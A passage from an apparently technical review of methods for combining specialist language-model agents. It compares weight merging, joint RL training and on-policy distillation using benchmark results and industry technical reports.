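Some of the tests are also very small. Scores on one tool-use test move in steps of 1/16 and on another in steps of 1/24, which implies 16 and 24 questions. On the larger test, RAM+ beat the tool-use specialist by 70.83 to 58.33, a lead of three questions. An appendix table in the same paper gives RAM+ 66.67 on this test, which would cut the lead to two. Of the 3.2 points by which RAM+ leads the best older rule overall, 1.2 come from three questions on these two tests. Yuan and colleagues report results for five values of r on the same twelve tests, and 0.1 was the best. The other nonzero values gave averages of 65.4 to 65.8, still ahead of DARE.

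They repeated the merge with mathematics, search and tool-use agents built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. RAM again did best on average. TIES and both DARE merges lost about 11 points on an instruction-following test, while RAM lost 2.5 and task arithmetic lost 1.1.

RAM is therefore a reasonable rule to try on full-weight RL agents, although Wu, Li and colleagues found it weaker than SAR-Merging on mathematics models. Yuan and colleagues trained no joint model, so their results don't show whether RAM can replace mixed training. They consider joint RL impractical when each task needs its own environment. The coding and tool-use tests also score single replies, and the tool-use tests only compare function calls with the expected ones, so a model never has to deal with the consequences of a bad call.

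### A comparison with joint training on AppWorld

McClendon did train a joint model, using AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes digital tasks across several simulated apps and hidden unit tests check the outcome. Starting from Qwen3-8B, McClendon used the same recipe to train one LoRA specialist on easy tasks, another on medium tasks, and the joint model on both. McClendon then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+. The table gives the share of test tasks completed, then a partial-credit score, which is the average share of unit tests passed per task.

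| | Easy (57 tasks) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | All 168 | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 15.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 6.6% | not reported |
| Easy specialist | 31.6% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Medium specialist | 29.8% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| Joint training | 36.8% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 0.54 |
| TIES merge | 35.1% | 8.3% | 0% | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8% | 10.4% | 0% | 15.5% | 0.46 |

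The joint model and the RAM+ merge both clearly beat the base checkpoint. McClendon found no significant difference in completed tasks between any two of the trained models the paper compares, and concluded that merging matches joint RL to within the differences this benchmark can detect.

#### Why this is not equivalence

The test found no significant difference between the joint model and the RAM+ merge, but it may well have had too little data to detect one. The joint model completed 27 tasks and the merge 26, and both completed 13 of the same tasks. The significance test depends on the 27 tasks that only one of them completed, which split 14 to 13 in favor of the joint model. With 27 such tasks, the result would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if the split had been at least 20 to 7, a lead of 13 tasks or 7.7 percentage points.

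Joint training scored 0.6 points higher than merging, with a 95% interval of roughly −5.5 to 6.7. Joint training improved on the base checkpoint by 9.5 points, and if merging had lost half of that improvement, an experiment of this size would usually have failed to detect the loss.

To show equivalence, a researcher would have to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that limit. With a limit of two points and models that disagreed as often as they did here, this would take about 1,500 tasks even if the true difference were zero. McClendon likewise describes the result as indistinguishability, not proven equivalence.

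More test tasks would not remove all the uncertainty either, because McClendon trained each model only once. The interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for how much the results might differ in a second training run.

#### The partial-credit scores

Partial credit favours joint training more clearly. The joint model scored 0.54 and the merges 0.45 and 0.46, and both differences were statistically significant. McClendon gives several reasons not to conclude that merging destroys ability:

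- The merges completed slightly more tasks than the medium specialist but had lower partial-credit scores, so the ranking depends on the measure.
- Choosing the better specialist for each task would have scored 0.58, so joint training did not produce an ability that the specialists lacked.
- The merges scored about the same as the average of the two specialists, which is what one might expect from averaging their weights.
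- With one training run per model, the difference may partly reflect luck in training.

The last reason is the strongest. The change in ranking is weak evidence, because one merge completed only one more task than the medium specialist and the other only three more. Partial credit also deserves some weight because the specialists were trained to maximise it. A merge that earns less of it than they do has probably lost some of what they learned, even if it completes as many tasks.

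#### Why the merge rules performed alike

The cosine similarity between the two specialists' task vectors rose from 0.002 after the first RL iteration to 0.10 after the ninth. For comparison, two checkpoints from the same run had a similarity of about 0.8. McClendon suggests that TIES and RAM+ perform alike because the specialists' changes are nearly orthogonal, so there is little conflict to resolve.

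For RAM, the use of LoRA is a simpler explanation. Both specialists adapted the same matrices, so about 65% of their changes were in the same positions. RAM averages all of these and has few unique changes left to protect. The signs of the shared changes agreed 51.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

The experiment was also an easy case for merging. The medium specialist completed 17 of the 57 easy tasks and the easy specialist 18, so there was little separate skill to combine. The merge was therefore closer to a model soup than to fix-then-merge with coding and refusal specialists. The runs lasted only about ten RL iterations, and no model completed more than one hard task.

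### Joint training of robot policies

In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They trained a LoRA specialist for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks, first by SFT on 50 demonstrations and then by RL.

| Average success (%) | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
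|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 65.6 | 76.2 | 10.6 |
| Joint training | 58.1 | 60.7 | 2.6 |
| Plain average | 49.6 | 52.3 | 2.7 |
| TIES | 52.9 | 54.2 | 1.3 |
| TSV-M | 54.7 | 61.4 | 6.7 |
| SSR-Merge | 58.9 | 62.8 | 3.9 |

TSV-M and SSR-Merge, a merging rule designed for LoRA, scored slightly higher than joint training, but every merge in the table scored at least 13 points below the specialists. The joint run was a fairly weak baseline. It had 600 RL steps for all 18 tasks, about as many as the specialists had combined, and a longer run might have improved it.

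The merges worked this well only because the specialists shared an action interface, the parts of the model that translate between its internal representation and the robot's physical movements. When each specialist adapted its own interface during SFT, four merge rules averaged a 17.0% success rate. Freezing the interface raised the average to 52.8% without making the specialists worse. Apparently, each specialist had adjusted its internal weights to suit its own interface, and averaging made them incompatible.

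Zhang and colleagues reached 74.1% with a method that uses the initial scene and instruction to choose which specialists to merge for each task. This is closer to routing, because the developer has to keep all the specialists.

### Released agents on complete tasks

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, ran a much harder test for language models. They merged four released specialists, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained by RL, and had the merged models complete whole tasks. The specialists covered online shopping, multi-turn tool use, answering questions with a search engine, and household tasks in a text-based world. The average in the table, which is used to calculate the retained gain, counts the household tasks twice, once for familiar settings and once for unfamiliar ones.

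| Success (%) | Shopping | Tool use | Search | Household, familiar | Household, unfamiliar | Average | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Specialists | 78.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 98.6 | 91.0 | 64.4 | 100 |
| Plain average | 4.8 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 19.8 | 16 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 35.9 | 46 |
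| TIES | 38.4 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 32.8 | 41 |
| RAM | 34.6 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 33.2 | 41 |
| WUDI-Merging | 38.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 41.1 | 56 |

WUDI-Merging, which adjusts the merged weights to reduce interference between the task vectors, was the best of the existing merging rules. RAM had no advantage over task arithmetic, even though it was designed for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

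The results on Llama 3.1 8B were even worse. Task arithmetic averaged 6.9%, below the base checkpoint's 12.4%. The best existing merging rule, Iso-C, averaged 17.7% and retained 13% of the gain. The tool-use specialist, one of the four merged, came from supervised training.

Li and colleagues used the same released tool-use agent as Yuan and colleagues, but their merges performed much worse on tool use. Yuan and colleagues tested single replies, and several merges matched or beat that agent. Li and colleagues tested conversations in which every turn had to be correct. No agent merged with an existing rule completed more than 2 of 100 tasks, while the base checkpoint completed 7. Merging the tool-use agent with only the shopping agent still left success at 1% or below. The two papers merged the tool-use agent with different agents, so the length of the task may not be the only reason for the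 gap, but good scores on single function calls don't guarantee that a merged agent can complete a conversation.

#### Whether RL is the cause

Merging SFT agents can fail in the same way. In *ARM*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged three agents trained on example trajectories. On τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with tool calls, the base Qwen3-8B model scored 32.0% and the specialist 43.8%. Plain averaging scored 19.1%, TIES 20.0% and task arithmetic 22.5%, all well below the base model.

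Results also varied unpredictably between base models. On a test of office tasks, the plain average scored 49.8% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.5% for the specialist. On Qwen2.5-7B, the plain average scored 4.8% and the specialist 40.0%.

Broken output formats explain some of these failures. In one office task, a merged model put its action inside a quoted string, which the software could not read, and the model then gave up. Of 106 office tasks, this model failed nearly two thirds, but Feng and colleagues found unreadable final answers in only 9, so most of its failures must have had other causes.

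Where the specialists come from may matter more than whether they learned by RL. Xie and colleagues trained their own agentic specialists, and their best merge retained 99% of the gain. Li and colleagues merged agents that came from several groups and had learned different ways of writing their actions. The specialists' source also differs between Ren and colleagues' good results on single replies and Wu, Li and colleagues' bad ones.

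Even agents trained by the same developer can lose performance when merged. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained their own RL specialists for customer service and puzzle games, and report in *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* that merging them substantially reduced performance. They also found that the result depended heavily on how the SFT stage before RL had gone.

### How small losses add up over many steps

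As in the earlier 30-step example, a small loss of reliability at each step can greatly reduce the number of tasks a merged agent completes. If all n steps have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Over 50 steps, this gives:

- 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% for a specialist that gets 99% of steps right
- 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22% for a merged model that gets 97% right.

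A loss of two points per step thus removes almost two thirds of the completed tasks.

Retained gain also depends on whether one measures steps or tasks. If the base checkpoint gets 95% of steps right, it completes about 8% of the tasks. Per step, the merged model has retained half of the specialist's gain, since its 97% is halfway between the base's 95% and the specialist's 99%. Per task, which is the measure that matters to a user, it has retained (22 − 8) / (61 − 8), or about 27%.

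Li and colleagues found a similar difference in shopping tasks, where they measured both complete successes and a task score that gives credit for a partly correct purchase. Task arithmetic retained 63% of the specialist's gain in task score but only 41% of its gain in complete successes. In a set of longer robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that merged SFT specialists met 54% to 61% of the goal conditions on average but completed only 14% to 28% of the tasks.

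The opposite happened on AppWorld, where the merges nearly matched joint training on completed tasks but fell behind on partial credit. The formula is only a rough guide, because agents can recover from some mistakes and real steps are rarely independent. Errors can be concentrated in a few tasks. For example, a merged model that always gets one tool's arguments wrong will fail every task that needs that tool, however short, but may do the rest as well as before. A mistake can also put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where another mistake is more likely, which makes the loss larger than the formula predicts.

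### Repairing a merged agent

One way to avoid these losses is to protect the agent's existing behaviour while adding another ability. *M2A* (2026) merges mathematical reasoning into a single coding agent. It identifies the directions in the weights that matter for the agent's behaviour and changes the weights only in the remaining directions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, this raised a Qwen3-8B agent's score from 44.0% to 51.2% with no further training. The result shows that merging can improve an agent on long tasks, but protecting one agent is easier than combining several that all need protection.

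Distillation is the main alternative to merging when several agents have to fit in one model. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on the specialists' attempts, then trained it further by on-policy distillation. With a 30-billion-weight model, the telecom specialist completed 92.8% of customer-service tasks and had a 76.4% chance of completing the same task four times in a row. After the first stage alone, the student scored 88.0% and 65.8%, so the single-attempt rate by itself would have understated how much less reliable it was. The second stage raised these scores to 92.2% and 74.7%.

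Li and colleagues' own method, BACAM, is somewhere between merging and distillation. It adds specialists one at a time, using a separate gate g between 0 and 1 for each weight:

merged = current model + g × (new specialist − current model)

The gates start at zero, so the process begins with the current model unchanged. It then repeats these steps:

1. The merged model attempts tasks in every environment, including the old ones.
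2. On the new task, the new specialist provides target probabilities for each token. On the old tasks, the model from before this merge provides them.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to bring the merged model closer to the new specialist, with a limit on how far its behaviour on each old task may drift.
4. For matrices where learning the new task would damage an old one, the method allows only smaller moves towards the new specialist.

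The tokens in an action, such as a search query or function call, have the same total weight as all the other tokens at that step. Otherwise, long passages of reasoning would outweigh the few tokens that determine what happens next.

On Qwen, BACAM averaged 62.8% and retained 97% of the specialists' gain. It scored 38% on tool use, where the other rules had failed almost completely and the specialist scored 30%. On Llama, it retained 91% of the specialists' gain. The Qwen average ranged from 56.0% to 62.8% across four orders of adding the specialists.

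BACAM needs no rewards or example answers, but it loses much of the convenience of merging because it trains as many parameters as full fine-tuning and needs a working environment for every task. It requires little interaction with those environments, however. Li and colleagues used 20 attempts per task in each of three rounds, and even one attempt per task per round gave an average of 44.0%, higher than any of the existing merge rules. They did not compare BACAM with joint RL, so it is unclear whether a developer who has all the environments should use them for this repair or for mixed training from the start.

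## What developers of large agent models report doing

The experiments comparing merging with mixed RL used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Several companies have built much larger agents, and their technical reports describe how they combined skills. These reports are weaker evidence than an experiment because each company trained one model with one method, and readers can't see how that model would have turned out with another. Most of these companies release their models' weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about how they combine skills, and their practice may differ.

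### Developers who merge weights

ByteDance built UI-TARS-2, a model with 230 billion parameters, by training several agents with RL from one SFT checkpoint. One agent searched for information in a browser, one handled general tasks on websites, one played games, and one could also use a terminal and other tools. The team then took a weighted average of the agents' parameters. It expected this to work because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to be linearly mode connected. Connectivity alone doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps the different agents' skills.

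The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* claims that the merged model performs almost as well as each specialist, but its results tables omit the specialists' scores. They compare UI-TARS-2 only with its SFT version, earlier models and other companies' systems. On a benchmark of website tasks, for example, the SFT model scored 83.7% and the model after RL scored 88.2%. Merging would have kept 85% of the browsing specialist's gain over the SFT model if that specialist scored 89%, but less than half if it scored 93%. Without the specialists' scores, readers also can't check whether interpolation diluted the agents' skills, as Yuan and colleagues would predict.

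The game results have the same gap. UI-TARS-2 averaged 59.8 across 15 games, up from 44.3 for the SFT model, on a scale where human performance is 100. Its score fell on three games, including Gem-11, where it dropped from 84.9 to 63.9. The merge may have caused that drop, but progress on Gem-11 had also stalled during RL.

ByteDance also tried mixed RL on a small scale, using search tasks that an agent could complete either through the screen alone or with extra tools. A model trained on both interfaces, with half as much data for each, still beat a screen-only specialist on screen-only tasks. The team concludes that merging takes fewer resources and mixed RL transfers skills better, but it compared the mixed model only with single-interface models, not with a merge of them.

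#### LongCat-Flash-Thinking

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used a more elaborate merge for a reasoning model with 560 billion weights. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) says the team trained separately because of negative transfer, as mixed-domain RL was inefficient and gave worse results. The team attributes this to differences in the model's responses across domains, which made consecutive training batches very different. Training on one domain after another helped somewhat, but made it hard to go back and improve an earlier skill.

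Meituan therefore trained three RL specialists, for science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks. It combined them as follows:

1. Rescale the task vectors to similar sizes, so that no specialist outweighs the others.
2. Drop some of the entries in each task vector, as DARE does.
3. Set to zero the entries whose direction is in the minority among the specialists, which resembles the sign election in TIES.

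The fused model then went through another round of RL on general tasks such as creative writing and following instructions, partly to prevent it from losing abilities such as safety after the merge.

Meituan describes the fused model as nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving one skill much further would make another worse. The report has a chart of the fused model's performance, but its main results table covers only the finished model, which scored 90.6% on AIME 2025 and 59.4% on a software repair benchmark. Without scores for the SFT checkpoint, the specialists and the fused model before general RL, readers can't tell from the table how much performance the merge lost or how much the last round of training recovered.

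The agentic specialist was also narrower than a general-purpose agent, because its RL data focused on mathematical problems that require tools. Its tasks therefore probably overlapped with those of the science and mathematics specialist. Merging these two is probably easier than merging a mathematics specialist with an agent that shops or browses the web.

#### Command A

Cohere merged specialist models twice while building its 111-billion-parameter model. It first merged six SFT specialists, then trained six more from the merged model and merged those. *Command A* calls the second group RL specialists in its overview, but its section on merging says they came from offline preference training, which uses fixed pairs of answers. The second merge is therefore only partial evidence about merging RL-trained models.

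Both merges were weighted averages. Cohere chose the weights by hand and by testing small changes to the best candidate so far. More complicated rules, including SLERP and task vectors, brought no significant improvement. Giving a specialist more weight usually improved the merged model in that specialist's domain, but the team found the losses in other domains much harder to predict. To find which specialist caused a loss, the team repeated the merge, leaving out one specialist at a time. The mathematics specialists with the highest reasoning scores were sometimes worse choices for merging, much as Horoi and colleagues found with image models.

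After the second merge, Cohere trained the model further with SFT, preference pairs and RL from human feedback. This "polishing" was meant to repair damage from merging and to improve the model's style. It also did more than any earlier stage to make the model safe and helpful. This may be partly because safety corrections are hard to keep in a merge, but polishing might have helped an unmerged model just as much. The finished model completed 60.0% of retail customer-service tasks on τ-bench, so a pipeline with two merges can produce a capable agent, but the score doesn't measure how good the agent was immediately after merging.

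### Developers who distil specialists

Xiaomi explicitly rejected weight merging for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) argues that merging often improves one skill while weakening another. Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety, then combined them by on-policy distillation.

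Xiaomi published the scores needed to calculate retained gain for distillation. The table covers the seven benchmarks on which the best teacher was a separate specialist. HMMT is a mathematics competition, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and BrowseComp consists of questions that require long web searches.

| Score (%) | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation | Retained gain |
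|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88 |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32 |

Xiaomi says that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but on BrowseComp the student gained less than a third as much as its teacher had. Its creative writing score also fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the table trained by SFT. Kim and colleagues also found an SFT specialist much harder to distil than an RL one, though the BrowseComp result is from a single benchmark and could have other explanations.

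The results above 100% may not come from distillation alone. By default, Xiaomi combines the teachers' guidance with an ordinary reward for successful attempts, so the student also gets some mixed RL. The table doesn't include a weight merge of the same teachers, so it can't confirm Xiaomi's stated reason for avoiding one.

#### Solar Open 2

According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage combined twelve specialist models into one with 250 billion weights. Five specialists covered agentic work: coding, general tool use, search, office tasks in a single workspace, and office tasks across several workspaces. The others covered mathematics, science, single-reply coding, following instructions, human preferences, safety, and when to abstain from answering.

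Upstage argues for on-policy distillation by raising the usual objection to SFT on the specialists' answers, which is that the student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. This doesn't explain why Upstage chose distillation over weight merging. The results tables include neither the specialists nor a merged model, so readers can't tell from them how much of each specialist's skill the student learned.

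The company does merge weights during pretraining. Extending the model's context length lowered its average score, and averaging four checkpoints from the run produced a better model than any of the four. These checkpoints were easier to merge than separately trained models would be, because they all came from the same run.

Unlike Xiaomi, Upstage did not reward successful attempts during distillation. It therefore needed only one attempt per prompt, but gave up a chance to make the student better than its teachers. Running the teachers still took considerable engineering. Upstage put them on separate machines, kept copies of all twelve in CPU memory, and loaded them onto the GPUs one at a time as needed.

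#### Other models from 2026

Many developers used some form of distillation in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven. Liang and colleagues also name Kimi K3, and cite GLM-4.5 as an earlier model built from specialists that went through several kinds of training. Its successor, GLM-5, used distillation to integrate or recover skills that had declined between training stages, according to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026).

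Xiaomi kept the method for its next model, MiMo-V2.5. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the model's teachers as a mixture of SFT models, RL specialists and a frozen copy of the student. Two reports from November 2026 describe the same approach in more specialised models. *Micius-Flash* (2026) covers a semiconductor engineering model with four SFT teachers, one of them for agentic tasks. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) covers a model small enough for a phone, with four RL teachers. Its developers chose distillation because mixed RL must reconcile competing updates, and the result of training on one domain after another can depend on the order.

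Some of these developers use "distillation" to mean different procedures. Upstage and DeepSeek compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while Motif 3 uses only the token the student wrote. When Liang and colleagues switched to the second approach in their own recipe, retained gain fell from 91.3% to 72.6%. One developer's success with distillation therefore doesn't guarantee that another's version will work.

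### Mixed RL in practice

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on mathematics, coding, structured output and tool use in a single RL run. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) write that this approach reduces forgetting because no domain is missing from training for long. However, the training system has to handle different rewards and environments at once. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues describe the method from outside NVIDIA, so the company may have had different reasons for using it.

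Rastogi and colleagues also changed their approach. Their first Aryabhata model began as a merge, but for the second they used one RL run on physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning, and averaged only checkpoints from that run. They warn that merged models can behave inconsistently and often need more training. However, Aryabhata 2 answers exam questions, which makes it a much easier case for mixed training than an agent that works in several environments.

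NVIDIA also trained the Nemotron-Cascade models on one domain after another, and for Nemotron-Cascade 2 it added distillation to recover or combine skills. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it used multi-teacher distillation, with an earlier version of the student as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covered. These models differ in size and purpose, so the choice of method may depend on the project, and the use of distillation for Ultra doesn't show that NVIDIA found mixed RL inadequate.

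Some developers use mixed RL before training specialists. Upstage ran RL on a broad set of tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, before it trained its twelve teachers. Its software grouped finished attempts by length and drew from every group, so each batch contained both short and long attempts. This should reduce the sudden changes between batches that Meituan blamed for its problems with mixed RL. Those problems may have come partly from how Meituan assembled its batches. Meituan later returned to mixed batches for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601.

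### Merging before distillation

By late 2026, some developers were starting distillation from a merge of their specialist models. One was the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where Liang and colleagues' recipe comes from. One of its six specialists handled business tasks that required several turns of tool use. The table gives its results and those for general reasoning.

| Score (%) | Agentic business tasks | General reasoning |
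|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Specialist in that domain | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Plain average | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| TIES | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| Plain distillation | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| Merge, then the full distillation recipe | 74.3 | 78.9 |

All three merges scored below the starting checkpoint in both domains. Plain distillation scored even lower on the agentic tasks, so switching from merging to distillation doesn't solve the problem by itself. The specialist scored less than two points above the starting checkpoint, which leaves little room to compare methods on these tasks.

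The experiment also included a control that Wu, Li and colleagues lacked in their study of released RL models. Liang and colleagues moved the starting checkpoint's weights towards those of one specialist at a time. Business understanding improved early, but agentic performance and general reasoning improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. In the plain average, each specialist counted for only a seventh. A merge can therefore lose a skill even without interference from the other specialists, because a small fraction of a specialist's change may bring no benefit.

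Repairing the merge took little compute by the standards of large models. The main distillation stage used 550 GPU hours and a short second stage used 35, not counting training the specialists.

At the online retailer JD.com, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five models that work with images and text. They applied DARE to the task vectors, then added a fifth of each to the base checkpoint. The base checkpoint averaged 58.1 across the five domains, and the best specialist in each domain averaged 70.9. The merged model scored 67.6, retaining 74% of the specialists' gain over the base. After 50 updates of distillation it reached 69.8, or 91% of that gain. The same distillation starting from the base checkpoint reached 66.5.

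A specialist was also a good starting point for distillation. The specialist for reading documents averaged 68.4 across all five domains, already more than the merge, and distillation starting from it reached 69.7. It had an advantage because Chang and colleagues had trained it from a checkpoint that already had mixed training, in the form of SFT on several domains. That checkpoint scored 65.9, below the merge, but it had no RL, so the difference doesn't show that merging is better than mixing. The tests of computer use are also limited, because they check whether the model can find the right place on a screen, not whether it can complete a task.

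### Why many developers distil

These reports suggest that developers often train specialists separately but don't rely on a weight merge alone. Cohere and Meituan trained their models further after merging, and many of the newer models use distillation. Weight merging is still in use, for example in K2-Horizon.

Merging may lose too much performance. The Kuaishou results support this for specialists that have moved far from the base checkpoint, but in controlled comparisons of specialists trained only with RL, a good merge did about as well as distillation. Developers' choices partly fit this pattern. ByteDance and Meituan merged specialists trained with RL from a shared SFT checkpoint, while Upstage and Kuaishou gave each specialist its own SFT before RL, then distilled them. But Cohere merged SFT specialists and Xiaomi distilled mostly RL specialists, so how far the specialists have moved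 can't be the only consideration.

Distillation is also more flexible than merging. A developer can add rewards, add prompts for a weak domain, or use an earlier version of the student as a teacher. Xiaomi plans to put distilled students back through specialised RL so that they become better teachers for the next model. A merged model can also be trained further, as Cohere's was, but the merge itself offers fewer ways to correct a particular skill.

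In principle, distillation can combine models with different architectures, which weight merging can't do. This advantage probably explains few of the choices described here, because most of the developers trained their specialists from a shared checkpoint. MNN-Pocket uses teachers with the same architecture and chat format as the student to make distillation easier.

A company with a large RL system may also find distillation convenient, since the student already generates attempts in that system and the teachers only have to score them. Upstage ran RL and distillation on the same software. This could make distillation attractive even if a merge would perform equally well.

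Some developers may have chosen distillation because prominent developers used it. Upstage cites DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi as earlier users, and other reports use the same name for the method. It is reasonable to copy a method that worked for a strong model, but doing so means ten reports of distillation aren't ten independent tests of it. Liang and colleagues complain that industrial reports offer little analysis of why the chosen designs work. Publication is also selective, because a company that tried merging and abandoned it, or found that it worked as well as distillation, has little reason to publish the numbers.
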